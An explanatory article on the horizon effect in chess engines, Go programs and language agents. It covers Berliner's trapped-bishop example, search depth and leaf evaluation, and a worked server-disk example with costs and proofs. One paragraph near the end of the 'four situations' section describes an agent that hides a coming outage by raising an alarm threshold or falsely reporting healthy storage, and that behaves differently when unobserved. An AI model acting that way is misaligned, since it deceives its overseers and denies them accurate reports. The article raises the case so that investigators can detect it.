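# The horizon effect in language agents: harm postponed beyond the reach of planning

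## What a planning horizon is and how language agents look ahead

The horizon effect is an error made by planners that look only a limited number of steps ahead. Such a planner explores some possible sequences of actions up to a set number of steps, scores the situation each one reaches, and takes the first action of the best-scoring sequence. If a loss is coming, delaying it until after the last step the planner examines can score better than dealing with it. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the effect and traced it to the interaction between how a chess program scores positions and the rule that ends its search. Limited search and rough scoring now also occur together in language agents, which are language models that act through tools or an interface over many steps.

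Suppose a language agent runs a server whose disk is filling up. It can delete temporary files, which takes seconds and frees a little space, or migrate the data to a larger disk, which takes the service offline for an evening. The agent plans three steps ahead, one step per day. If it does nothing, the disk fills on Wednesday, within those three days. If it deletes files, the disk doesn't fill until the following week, so the plan shows a working server with no downtime. The agent therefore deletes files, and the next day it makes the same comparison and deletes files again. This only delays the interruption, because each deletion frees less space than the last and the data keeps growing. Some weeks later the disk fills in the middle of a working day, which is worse than the planned evening of downtime would have been.

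### States, leaves and scores

The vocabulary for describing lookahead comes from game-playing programs. A *state* is how things stand at one moment (disk 95 percent full, database running), and an *action* turns one state into another. A *search tree* has the present state as its root and a branch for every available action, each leading to a state with branches of its own. The *lookahead depth* is the number of future steps the planner considers before it stops. In games the unit of depth is the *ply*, one move by one player. A state at which the search stops is a *leaf*.

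In a very small game, every leaf can be a finished game with a known result. Chess is far too large for that. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, puts the chess game tree at 10⁴⁷ positions. A tree with *w* branches at every state and depth *d* has *w*ᵈ leaves, so each extra step multiplies the work. Chess programs therefore stop early and score each leaf instead of searching further. This score, the *leaf evaluation*, is typically a weighted sum of features such as material (the pieces each side has left), mobility and king safety. *Backup* then carries the leaf scores up the tree to rate the first action.

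Plaat's example is small enough to work through by hand. One player has three moves, here labelled A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The player wants a high number and the opponent wants a low one.

| First move | Values after the three replies | Backed-up value | Score if the search stops after one ply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 | 7 |
| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 | 1 |

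After A the opponent will pick the reply worth 1, so A is worth 1 despite the 6. By the same reasoning B is worth 2 and C is worth 1, so the player should choose B. The last column shows the material counts that Plaat assigns to the three intermediate positions. A program that stopped searching at those positions would also choose B, but would value it at 7 instead of 2. The error does no harm in this tree because B is the best move anyway, but if the count for B had been 1, the program would have picked A.

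An agent on a server usually has no opponent, so it values each state by its best continuation instead of its worst. In the same tree, that would make A and C worth 6 and B only 4. The leaf evaluation matters just as much under either rule, since every value that reaches the root began as a score at a leaf. Plaat calls it a basic assumption of the method that deeper searches approximate the true value better. In the server example, looking three steps ahead was not enough, but looking thirty steps ahead might have been.

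The agent in the example also planned afresh every day. It used *receding-horizon* planning, which control engineers call model predictive control. An agent that plans this way looks a few steps ahead, takes one action and then plans again from the new state. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) list three things an agent needs for coherent long tasks: explicit lookahead, backup and receding-horizon planning. They describe ordinary step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which picks the action with the best local score and cannot revise that choice in light of what follows. They prove that in some environments every such policy gets no reward, while a single step of true lookahead finds the best possible result. Replanning helps because the agent can correct its plan when events depart from it. But it also lets the agent keep postponing a loss, because the end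 of the plan moves one day later each day and the loss moves with it.

### Trying actions out

Many language agents do no planning of this kind. At each step, they map the latest observation to the next action, as Li, Wang and colleagues observe in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of how agents predict the results of their actions. Agents that do look ahead get future states from the environment, a model's prediction of the environment, or the text of the model's own reasoning.

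*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of search in the environment. Its agent carried out tasks on self-hosted copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. From the current page, it sampled 20 suggestions for the next action from a language model and kept the five most frequent as branches. It executed each one and put the resulting pages in a queue, to score and expand the most promising first. Paths were at most five actions long, and the search ended after 20 expansions or as soon as a page scored above a threshold. A full tree of that width and depth would have 3,125 leaves, so the agent explored only a small part of it. To return to an earlier page, it reset the site and replayed the actions that had led there.

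A language model, GPT-4o, evaluated the leaves. It used the task, screenshots of the pages so far and the earlier actions to rate the current state as a success (1), a failure (0), or not yet a success but on the way to one (0.5). Each page's score was the average of 20 such ratings. For backup, the agent simply went to the best page it had found.

On the 910 tasks of the VisualWebArena benchmark, search raised the success rate from 18.9 to 26.4 percent. Koh and colleagues also varied the search depth on a subset of 200 tasks, with the branching factor fixed at five. Success was 24.5 percent without search, 32.0 percent at depth one, 35.0 at depth two, 35.5 at depth three and 37.0 at depth five. Most of the gain came by depth two. When they replaced GPT-4o's judgment with the benchmark's own check of whether the task was done, success rose to 43.5 percent, so perfect scoring of the states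 at the end of the search helped more than going from depth one to depth five. The score measured only progress on the task. If the task is to free some disk space, deleting temporary files scores a 1 even if the deletion causes harm a month later.

Success rates have since risen. *WebOperator* (2025), a tree search with safer backtracking, reached 54.6 percent on the related WebArena benchmark with GPT-4o, compared with 19.2 percent for Koh and colleagues. Some systems now save the machine's state instead of resetting and replaying. *DeltaBox* (2026) makes checkpoints of an agent's sandbox and rolls back to them within milliseconds, and *Planarian* (2026) copies a whole sandbox at any node of the tree. The tests of *Planarian* included nine system-administration tasks, which are similar to the server migration in the example. An agent with such a tool could try the migration on a copy first.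 It would be harder to test what happens over three weeks, because the copy's disk fills no faster than the original's unless someone also simulates the traffic.

Planning no longer requires a fixed depth or numerical scores either. In Li, Cheng and colleagues' *TreeFlex* (2026), the model writes a short summary of every state it saves, reads all the summaries, and decides which state to resume and what to do there. A single node may cover many turns of work. Because the model evaluates states from its own summaries, a side effect they leave out is unlikely to influence its choice. Depth also varies by field. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives typical depths of 8 to 20 steps for mathematics and 3 to 5 for tasks that retrieve documents. For autonomous agents it gives only "task horizon" and no number, which leaves open what happens after the task.

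### Simulating the outcome

An agent can search by trying actions in its environment only if it can undo them. On a live website it often cannot. An order, for example, is hard to take back once placed. For this reason, *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces WebDreamer, an agent that predicts the results of actions before taking them. It does this with a *world model*, which takes a state and a candidate action and predicts the next state. For language agents, the prediction is usually text, such as a description of how a page will change.

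Depth here is the number of simulated steps. Of the 16 methods that Li and colleagues tabulate in their survey, five look one step ahead, eight look several steps ahead, two follow a plan to its end, and one compares candidates without simulating any steps. The leaf is the last imagined state, and a language model or a trained value function scores it. That score may be wrong, as before, but now the imagined state may also never come about.

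Chen and Chen (2026) describe a clear case of the latter in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*. In a text-based household game, an agent had to look at a CD under a lamp. It was standing at the garbage can where it had just seen the CD. Its best action was to pick up the CD, and it rated that action 7.34 out of 9. It then simulated going to the garbage can, which does nothing in the game when the agent is already there, and wrote that it would find the CD on arrival. This hopeful description raised its rating for going to the garbage can from 6.82 to 7.47, above its rating for picking up the CD.

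Over 1,590 such decisions, showing three models the true next observation raised their accuracy by 8 to 11 percentage points, while their own simulations changed it by at most 1.2 points. Simulation did help over whole games, where one model's success rate rose from 81.3 to 90.3 percent. Chen and Chen attribute this gain to the agent restating, at the moment of choice, what it already believed about each option. If this also holds in slower environments, a model's simulations will include the full disk when it already expects the disk to fill, but seldom otherwise.

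### Deliberating in the reasoning trace

The third form needs no separate search program. A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, in which it may consider an action, predict the response and continue from there. Some developers train for this directly. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) treats the world model as a simulator inside the agent, which produces a forecast and uses it to choose an action.

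In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) extracted search trees from 9,696 reasoning traces by 14 models for a board game in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. They had a language model read each trace and list every move explicitly considered in it, together with the anticipated replies. Depth is the longest chain of moves in a trace, and it averaged 1.78 plies across the models. A leaf is a move that is mentioned in the trace but not explored further.

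The evaluation is harder to locate. It may be a phrase ("this blocks the threat") or may not appear in the text, so the researchers had to supply a scoring formula and fit it to the moves the models made. They had to infer the backup in the same way. A search program's code guarantees that a bad leaf lowers the rating of the action that leads to it, but nothing guarantees this in a reasoning trace, and a model can write down a disaster three steps ahead and still choose the action that leads there. Outsiders often cannot check whether this has happened, because the makers of proprietary models release only summaries of the reasoning.

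### Four situations that look alike from outside

The server's log would show that every day the agent deleted temporary files and did not migrate the data. At least four different situations could produce this log.

The agent may miss the harm because its world model leaves out the growth of the database, so that no path in its tree ends in a full disk at any depth. The survey by Li and colleagues mentions a 2026 study by Gupta and colleagues in which language models often failed to predict cascading side effects in the systems of a simulated company, where much of the state is hidden. To avoid this kind of error, the agent needs better knowledge of the server, because searching deeper with the same world model would not reveal the harm.

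The agent may instead have seen the full disk in the tree, on the path where it does nothing, and chosen deletion because that moved the full disk past the last step. Of the four cases, only this one is the horizon effect in Berliner's strict sense. It resembles plain ignorance because, as Berliner (1974) wrote in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving*, "anything that is not detectable at evaluation time does not exist" for the program. But the two respond differently to added lookahead. If an agent showing the horizon effect can look a few steps further, the loss comes back into view and the agent should migrate the data, unless it finds another deletion that pushes the loss out again.

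Training can produce the same log without any lookahead. Li and colleagues reward TreeFlex on programming tasks with a 1 if the official tests pass and a 0 otherwise, regardless of what happens to the code afterwards. An agent that learned server maintenance in one-week episodes would always have been rewarded for deletion and never for migration. Many training objectives also discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a loss fifty steps away counts for about half a percent of its size. This limit comes from what the training rewarded, so searching deeper when the agent acts will not remove it if the scores at the leaves come from the same training.

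Finally, the agent may expect the outage and hide it, for instance by raising the disk alarm's threshold or reporting that storage is healthy. A short horizon alone can't explain this, because the agent has to represent both the harm and the person who would object to it. An investigator would look for signs that the agent expected the outage and for a change in its behaviour when it has reason to think nobody is checking, neither of which can be inferred from a long run of deletions.

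## How chess programs came to postpone losses they could not avoid

The cause of a bad move is easier to find in a chess program than in the server's log, because anyone with the code can trace the move to the leaf whose score led the program to choose it. Christopher Strachey in 1952 and Richard Greenblatt in 1967, among others, had seen game programs make such errors. Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, was the first to catalogue their causes, in his research at Carnegie Mellon University.

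Berliner wanted to know why chess programs had stopped improving. Greenblatt's program had reached a rating just below the median for human tournament players, and Berliner found that no program had done reliably better since. The best ones searched about five plies deep. In his 1973 paper, Berliner argued that nobody could extend programs of this design to master level.

In his simplest example of the horizon effect, a program searches a single ply and scores positions by counting pieces. White's queen can take a rook, which would make the material level, while every other move leaves White behind, so the program takes the rook. Black then captures the queen at ply two, but the program counted the pieces at ply one, before that loss.

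Programmers already knew about this kind of blunder and usually defended against it with a quiescence search, which plays out the captures available at a leaf before scoring it. Berliner showed that a program with this defence could still go wrong in a way that was harder to notice.

### The trapped bishop

His main example is a position in which White is about to lose a bishop. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article, gives the moves in modern notation. A lowercase letter and a number name each square, capital letters name the pieces (B for bishop, R for rook, N for knight), and an x marks a capture. A move without a capital letter is a pawn move.

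A black pawn attacks the bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then pushes another pawn to c4 and the bishop has nowhere safe to go. A human player sees at once that the bishop is lost and looks for the best way to play on without it. Berliner's program searches three plies, plays out any captures at the end of each line, and then counts the pieces.

| White's plan | Ply 1 (White) | Ply 2 (Black) | Ply 3 (White) | Black's next move | Loss in the leaf score |
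|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat at once | Bb3 | c4 | any move | takes the bishop (a capture, so it counts) | a bishop |
| Give up a pawn first | e5 | dxe5 | Bb3 | c4 (no capture, so it does not count) | a pawn |
| One turn later, give up a rook for a bishop | Rxd7 | Nxd7 | Bb3 | c4 (no capture, so it does not count) | a rook for a bishop |

If White retreats at once, the pawn push to c4 comes at ply two and the program finds that the bishop is lost. It then tries the pawn move e5, which attacks a black knight. Black could take the bishop, but White would take the knight in return, so Black does better to capture the pawn. White retreats the bishop to b3 and the main search stops. Black could now win the bishop by pushing to c4, but the quiescence search tries only captures, and none of them wins it. The program therefore evaluates the position as a pawn down with the bishop safe, and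 plays e5.

After Black takes the pawn, the program searches three plies again from the new position. Black's push to c4 is again at ply two, where it wins White's bishop. To delay this loss, the program needs another move that forces a reply and gives up less material than a bishop. Berliner expected it to choose Rxd7, which gives up a rook for Black's bishop. Black recaptures, White retreats the bishop to b3, and the search again ends just before the pawn push.

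In the usual count, where a pawn is worth 1, a bishop 3 and a rook 5, White loses 3 points through these two delays, as much as the bishop is worth, and then loses the bishop as well. The agent that keeps deleting files from the server follows the same pattern, except that in chess the loss from each delay is immediately visible on the board. Berliner wrote that he had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind, but he gave no count of how often it happened.

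The position produces the error in a three-ply search, but Berliner noted that it is fairly easy to construct examples for any depth. If White retreats at once, the threat appears at ply two. Each delaying move and its reply push it two plies further away, so one such pair hides the threat from a three-ply search, two pairs from a five-ply search, and four pairs from a nine-ply search. A deeper search makes the error harder to commit, because the program needs more delaying moves that Black has to answer, but the error does more damage when the program finds enough of them.

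### Two searches with different rules

Berliner traced the error to a difference between the two parts of the search. The main search covers every kind of move, but the quiescence search covers only a few kinds, in this case captures, because otherwise it would never end. Only the main search, therefore, can detect a threat that depends on a quiet move, such as the push to c4.

By inserting e5 and its reply, the program delays the pawn push from ply two, where the main search would find it, to ply four, which only the quiescence search covers. Although nobody programmed it to hide the loss, it chooses lines by comparing leaf scores, and the lines that delay the threat past the main search score best because the quiescence search misses it.

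This explains why the errors looked arbitrary to people watching. The program detected the threat and reacted to it every time. If it had never detected the threat, it would have lost the bishop but kept the pawn and the rook.

The negative form of the effect should therefore disappear if the main search and the leaf search consider the same moves, and Berliner built his program CAPS-II to work this way. To keep the search from growing without limit, he made it very selective, with only 1.5 to 3 branches per position. CAPS-II regularly reached ten plies and solved many tactical problems, but it played complete games poorly, partly because it lacked the knowledge to judge quieter positions. Berliner also considered two ways to keep the ordinary design. One was Greenblatt's method of checking a promising line two plies further on, and the other was to record threats for the leaf search to re-examine.

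### Gains taken too early

Berliner used the term *negative horizon effect* for cases where the program makes diversions that only delay an unavoidable loss. He also described a *positive horizon effect*, which earlier writers had largely overlooked. Here the program takes a gain when it could have had a larger one by waiting, or pursues a gain that it cannot keep.

In Berliner's example of a premature gain, White has a pawn close to the far end of the board, where it would become a queen. A three-ply search shows that pushing the pawn immediately forces Black to give up a knight to stop it. This leaves White ahead, but White then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult. If White first played two quiet bishop moves, Be5 and Bd4, the pawn would get through safely and White would win a whole queen. That gain lies beyond ply three, so the program takes the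 smaller one. Berliner thought a program should treat such a pawn like money in the bank and survey the ways to spend it before spending it.

A temporary gain arises in much the same way as the bishop's false rescue. In another of his positions, White wants a knight on the central square e5, but Black can drive it away with a pawn move. A program that searches five plies ahead exchanges a pair of pawns and then trades rooks, so the knight reaches e5 at ply five and the leaf score includes a bonus for a well-placed knight. Black drives the knight away at ply six, beyond the search. By then White has made an irreversible pawn exchange for nothing.

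Berliner's text does not entirely separate the two effects. His first definition of the negative effect also covers diversions that make an unachievable consequence appear achievable, which would include the knight on e5. The premature gain is more distinct because its leaf score can be accurate, since White does win a knight for the pawn. Berliner therefore did not blame the tree search for that error, and said that even a five-ply search could not be expected to find the right plan. The program would need knowledge that a gain of this kind may be available later in a better form.

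### Deeper searches and the same defect

Chess programmers mostly did not follow CAPS-II. *Research Re* (2024) recounts that by 1973 computers had become fast enough for Chess 4.0 to win by searching every move to a fixed depth, with a quiescence search at the leaves. Berliner had criticised this design, but it achieved more than he predicted. Marsland (1991) reports in *Computer Chess and Search* that Belle, a program with special hardware for chess, earned a US master rating in 1983. Marsland took Belle's tournament success as perhaps the best evidence that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of chess knowledge.

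The horizon effect survived in these stronger programs. Friedel tested commercial chess computers in 1983 and found that he could provoke it. In one position his king could capture a trapped knight at once, but the computer would then win the game with its king and pawns, so he moved his king a step away from the knight instead.

The computer, a CC Sensory 9 on a low playing level, had a simple winning move with its king. Its search showed that this move would allow White to come back and take the knight, which could not be saved in any case. The computer instead gave up a pawn, which pushed the capture past the end of its search. Two moves later it gave up another pawn for the same reason. It needed those pawns to win, and without them the game was a draw.

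Friedel explained why he had to move his king away from the knight first. With the king next to the knight, the search would have found the knight lost in every line, and the computer would have had no reason to sacrifice pawns for it. The trick needed a loss close enough for the search to find but far enough away for a pawn sacrifice to push it beyond the search's depth. Only losses near that limit produce this behaviour, so a program can play well in most positions and still fail badly in a few.

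In 1991 Marsland called the horizon effect an "unresolved defect" and wrote that all programs showed it, though less often if their quiescence searches used more chess knowledge. In his example, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, a bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with a pawn, then with another when the bishop takes the first. An eight-ply search has room for four such blocks, so it may end with four pawns lost and the queen apparently saved, although the queen is lost anyway.

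Modern engines have no trouble with the old test positions. When Friedel republished his article in 2020, he wanted readers to see how a 1983 program would have played one of them, in which Black could throw away a win by giving up four pawns to save a rook. He couldn't arrange this because the engine on the web page won easily, even with a thousandth of a second per move.

This proves only that the losses in those positions now lie well inside the search. *Giraffe* (2015), which describes a chess engine, points out that searching deeper cannot solve the problem, because there will always be a horizon. It adds that reduced forms of the effect may remain if the quiescence search examines too few moves. The error therefore remains possible, but the examples from the 1970s and 1980s do not show how often it still makes a strong engine lose a game.

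### When the leaf score is learned

The next large change was in the leaf evaluation. Earlier engines scored positions with handwritten formulas. In 2020 Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, began scoring them with a small neural network of a type first developed for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It kept the rest of its design, including the tree search that skips branches unable to affect the choice of move. According to *PAWN* (2026), Stockfish 18 has a rating of 3692, against an estimated 2747 for the original version, which would be expected to win none of the games in a hundred-game match.

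According to *Chess AI* (2021), this network was trained to predict the score that the old hand-written evaluation would return after a search of moderate depth. A leaf score from the network therefore includes an estimate of what the next few moves would bring, and *Chess AI* describes the network as a multiplier of search depth. The network runs at about half the speed of the old formula, but its better scores more than make up for this.

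In Berliner's position, such a network might give a low score to a bishop on b3 with a black pawn ready to advance to c4, even though no capture is available. Sacrificing the e-pawn would then appear to gain nothing. But the network learned from a search that had its own limit, so the training scores would not have reflected any delayed loss that the search missed.

Engine builders still use quiescence search to settle the positions at the end of a search, even when a neural network scores them. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), which concerns the training data for these networks, lists quiescence search among the basic components of an engine and gives the horizon effect as the reason for it. Its example is a search that ends by winning a pawn and misses the loss of a rook on the next move. This is only indirect evidence that the effect remains a concern in engine design, because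 it comes from how people build the programs and not from a recorded game in which a current engine postponed a loss.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

Plaat describes how early Monte Carlo programs for the board game Go judged a position using random games instead of a leaf evaluation formula. They played random moves from the position until the game was over, recorded a win or a loss, and repeated this many times. In the mid-2000s, programmers combined these playouts with a growing search tree, and Go programs improved quickly.

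A playout that reaches the end of the game has no horizon in Berliner's sense, since its score comes from a finished game. But the program can try only a sample of the possible continuations, so if a loss depends on one exact sequence of replies, the sample may miss that sequence, or averaging the scores may hide the loss.

The best-known candidate for a late horizon effect comes from DeepMind's AlphaGo, a descendant of these programs that combined tree search with neural networks. In March 2016 it played five games against the champion Lee Sedol and won four. It was ahead in the fourth game when Lee played an unexpected move in the centre, move 78, and AlphaGo answered badly. NPR's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) reported that, according to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, the program estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent at move 79,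 and the estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo then made a run of poor moves and eventually resigned.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this game as a known failure and attributes it to "myopic look-ahead search". According to the paper, Lee's move was so unlike the positions in earlier games that AlphaGo failed to work out its significance. That would explain the bad answer at move 79, but overlooking a threat differs from what Berliner's programs did, which was to find a threat and then postpone it beyond the depth of their search.

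The moves after 87 look more like postponement, because AlphaGo kept making moves that lost ground. Irpan (2016), an AI researcher who wrote about each game during the match, preferred to explain them by AlphaGo's objective, which was to maximise its chance of winning regardless of the margin. Once its search rated the position as lost, a wild move that would win if the opponent blundered could score higher than a solid move that would lose slowly. Lee did not blunder, so each wild move left AlphaGo worse off and made another look even more necessary.

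Irpan had seen the same thing when he tested this kind of search on tic-tac-toe. If the opponent had two ways to complete a line, the program blocked neither and instead lined up two of its own marks elsewhere, which could help only if the opponent failed to complete a line.

The program's estimates of its chance of winning should differ under the two explanations. Under the horizon effect, the estimate should recover after each delaying move, because the search scores the loss as averted, and fall when the search reaches the loss again. If the program is gambling, its estimate should stay low throughout, and it should pick whichever move keeps its chance highest. Irpan considered his explanation the most likely but called such theories guesswork, because AlphaGo chose its moves by averaging an enormous number of computations that nobody could readily interpret. The game is weak evidence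 that a program with strong learned evaluation postpones losses, though it is good evidence that such a program can miss a decisive reply.

The fifth game shows the risk of judging from the moves alone. At move 58, AlphaGo made an exchange that killed a group of its own stones, which looked like another collapse. *Challenge Match*, a commentary by Fan, Gu and Zhou published by DeepMind, reports that, unlike in the fourth game, the program's estimated chance of winning had barely changed. Two moves later, the dead stones helped make possible an attack that would have failed before. By move 68 the estimate had passed 70 percent, and AlphaGo went on to win.

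## When postponing harm is the best move for a planner with limited depth

Friedel's chess computer gave up its pawns because the loss of its knight lay near the limit of its search. Some arithmetic explains why the limit matters, and it shows that a planner can postpone harm without making any mistake in its own calculations. A planner of depth k gives each plan the value

V = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ + L(sₖ)

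where r₁ to rₖ are the rewards of the k steps (a cost is a negative reward), sₖ is the state in which the plan ends, and L is the leaf evaluation. The planner takes the first action of the plan with the highest V. Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2018), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, use the same kind of sum for players in auctions and markets. They distinguish games like chess, where only the leaf counts and every r is zero, from repeated games, where payoffs build up along the way. The server belongs with the repeated games, since each deletion and each outage has its own cost.

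If L gave the true value of the best continuation from every leaf, looking one step ahead would be enough. An error that is the same at every leaf is also harmless, because it doesn't change how the leaves compare. The planner goes wrong when L overestimates some reachable leaves more than others. The horizon effect arises this way only if an action can delay the harm, delaying it lowers the score over the planned steps less than a repair would, and L leaves out harm still to come.

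### The server example with costs

Suppose the disk will fill in three steps, and this failure carries a penalty of 10. Deleting files carries a penalty of 1 and delays the failure by one step. Migrating the data carries a penalty of 4 and prevents the failure permanently. The leaf evaluation is zero, so the agent counts only the penalties that fall within its plan. If two plans have the same total penalty, it chooses the one that acts sooner.

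An agent that plans three steps ahead assigns a penalty of 10 to doing nothing, because the disk fills on the third step, and a penalty of 4 to migrating. Deleting files once moves the failure to the fourth step, which the plan does not cover, so the agent assigns that option a penalty of 1 and chooses it. One step has now passed and the deletion has delayed the failure by one step, so the failure is again three steps away and the agent makes the same comparison.

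Suppose instead that migration is possible only in the first five steps and there are only enough files for eight deletions. The agent deletes files at each of the first eight steps, and the disk fills at step 11. The total cost is 18, compared with 4 for migrating at the start. If migration had stayed possible, the agent would have migrated at the ninth step, when the choice became 4 for migrating or 10 for a full disk, for a total of 12.

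The agent migrates at once if there are no files to delete or if the penalty for a deletion is raised to 5. Raising the penalty for a full disk has no such effect. Even if that penalty were 1,000, the agent would still compare 1 for a deletion with 4 for migrating, because the plan with the deletion ends before the disk fills. Its total penalty would then be 1,008. A larger penalty for an outcome therefore does not stop a planner from postponing it, as long as the outcome falls outside the plan and the leaf evaluation misses it.

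If the failure is due in t steps, an agent that plans k steps ahead needs k − t + 1 deletions to push it past step k. Each deletion carries a penalty of 1, so postponing looks better than migrating until the agent plans deep enough for k − t + 1 to reach 4.

| Depth (failure due in 3 steps) | Deletions needed | Cost of postponing | Cost of migrating | First action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | wait |
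| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | delete |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | delete |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 | delete |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | tie |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 | migrate |

At depth two, the agent cannot yet foresee the failure, so it waits one step and starts deleting when the failure comes within its planning depth. At depths three to five, it foresees the failure and gives something up to postpone it beyond that depth. Friedel's chess computer sacrificed its pawns in the same range. At depth six, both plans can start immediately, so the preference for acting sooner does not decide between them.

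Extra depth within the band helps little. A planner of depth five also deletes files through the first five steps, while migration is still possible. At step seven, its two remaining deletions can no longer push the failure past the end of its plan, so it leaves them unused and lets the disk fill. Its total is 16.

The band is wider when each delay lasts longer. In the original story, one deletion kept the disk from filling for about a week. If each step is a day and the agent needs one deletion for every seven days it has to cover, then with the other values unchanged, it postpones at every depth up to 23 days, is indifferent from 24 to 30, and migrates at 31 or more.

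The result also depends on how the agent breaks ties. Because the agent deletes files as soon as it can, it keeps the failure three steps away, where postponing it carries a small penalty. Suppose instead that an agent of depth five acts as late as possible when plans have equal penalties. It waits for two steps, and the failure is then due at the end of the current step. Pushing the failure beyond the planning horizon would now take five deletions, so the agent migrates, which has a lower penalty of 4. At depth three, waiting does not lead the agent to migrate, because even then it needs only three deletions.

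A better leaf evaluation can make up for some of the missing depth. Suppose L adds a fraction p of the cost of failure whenever a plan ends with the disk still on course to fill. At depth three, postponing now costs 1 + 10p and migrating still costs 4, so the agent migrates once p exceeds 0.3. The threshold is 0.2 at depth four and 0.1 at depth five. The size of the harm now matters too. If failure costs 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold at depth three falls to 0.003.

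The leaf evaluation can therefore be quite inaccurate and still prevent the error, provided it rates a migrated server better than one whose disk is filling. Lowering both servers' scores by the same amount does not change the planner's choice. Koh and colleagues' judge would in effect have p = 0 for any harm that comes after the task.

### Proofs about short lookahead

These results depend on the particular numbers chosen. Wang and colleagues prove more general results for deterministic environments, where each action has one known outcome. They do not assume that the scores guiding their greedy policy reflect later outcomes.

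According to their Proposition 3.1, such a policy can do arbitrarily badly. For any state in which the policy scores action a above action b, one can build an environment where a leads to a dead end and b leads to a state whose only exit gives reward M. The policy chooses a and receives nothing, while the best policy receives M, which can be arbitrarily large.

Proposition 3.2 extends this to beam search, which keeps the B best partial plans at each step instead of one. In the proof, the agent has B + 1 decoy actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The decoys fill the beam, the search discards the good action at the first step, and the final reward is zero. Widening the beam helps in any particular environment, but for every width there is another environment with enough decoys to fill the beam.

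In Proposition 3.3, the planner faces the first environment again, now with one step of lookahead. It simulates each action, finds the reward of M that follows b, and chooses b. One step of lookahead here covers two rewards, one for the action itself and one for the next action, so it corresponds to a depth of two in the formula at the start of this section.

The distinction matters for the result closest to the horizon effect, Proposition B.1 in their appendix, where depth k covers exactly k rewards. (With k = 1 in this sense, the planner in Proposition 3.3 would see no difference between a and b.) Proposition B.1 considers an episode of H steps and a planner that ignores all rewards after step k. If R is the largest reward or penalty a single step can bring, there are environments in which the planner falls short of the best possible total by at least

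R × ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. For an episode of 31 steps, the shortfall is at least 7R at depth 3, 3R at depth 9 and R at depth 15.

To prove this, Wang and colleagues divide the episode into segments of k + 1 steps. At the start of each segment, the agent chooses between a good path and a decoy. Both paths give zero reward for the first k steps. On the last step, the good path gives a reward of R and the decoy gives nothing, and both lead to the next segment. The planner sees k zeros either way, so it chooses the decoy, which the tie-breaking score favours. By the time the reward comes into view, the agent can no longer switch paths, so it makes the same mistake in every segment.

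The tie is not essential to the proof. If the decoy gave a tiny immediate reward, the planner would strictly prefer it and lose almost as much. Replacing the missed reward with a penalty at the end of the decoy path extends the bound to delayed harm. The proof does depend on the leaf evaluation being zero. If the leaf evaluation assigned the good path a high enough value at step k, the planner would choose correctly in every segment.

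The planner in Proposition B.1 has no information about what happens after its last step, whereas the server agent can foresee the failure. In the server example, the agent's own actions also keep recreating the bad choice, which doesn't happen in the proof.

All four propositions are worst-case results. For any given planner, the proofs construct an environment that defeats it, much as Berliner could construct a chess position to defeat any search depth. No planner of limited depth can therefore be guaranteed to do well everywhere. The proofs do not show how often real tasks combine a decoy, a harm just beyond the planner's depth, and no way to undo earlier actions. All three might be present when an agent manages a server with a growing database, but probably none are when it looks up a fact.

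### Whether reasoning is greedy

Wang and colleagues conclude more broadly that step-by-step reasoning is not planning. This follows from their propositions only if a language model that reasons behaves like their greedy policy. They treat the two as the same by definition, and their experiments represent reasoning with a rule that picks the action with the highest immediate score. Such a rule cannot look ahead, whatever a model might do when it writes out its thoughts.

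A score for the next step can also contain information about later ones. If each action's score equalled the total reward obtainable after it, the greedy policy would be optimal. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025) show in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* that this is possible in principle for models that predict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They prove that each such model corresponds to one that scores whole sequences. The correspondence is a special case of the soft Bellman equation, which defines the value of a step as its reward plus a smoothed maximum of the values that can follow. The result concerns what such models can represent, and does not show that a particular model's preference for deleting files reflects next month's outage.

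In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro puzzles in which it had to rearrange towers of blocks in as few moves as possible. It found optimal plans for some puzzles with more than 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA, a conventional planning program, had difficulty with about 25. A policy whose scores ignored everything after the next move would be unlikely to do this.

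But a simple method solves these puzzles, which is to dig out each target block in turn and stack it. When Bohnet and colleagues put two target blocks in each tower, so that this method no longer gave the shortest plan, the model still solved about 58 percent of the puzzles. The share it solved optimally fell from 21 to 10 percent, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary. The model may have learned a good method for a familiar kind of problem without weighing later consequences each time. For server maintenance, a learned habit of migrating early would work as well as lookahead until the situation differed from those in training.

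Written reasoning does not settle the question either. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examines a model trained by reinforcement learning on a three-by-three board game. In one example, the model wrote a conditional plan in which its move would force the opponent to block and lead to a win. The move was optimal, but the same text described the board incorrectly. In another, the model chose an optimal move after stating that one square was empty when six were. The written plan was evidently not a record of a search from the actual position.

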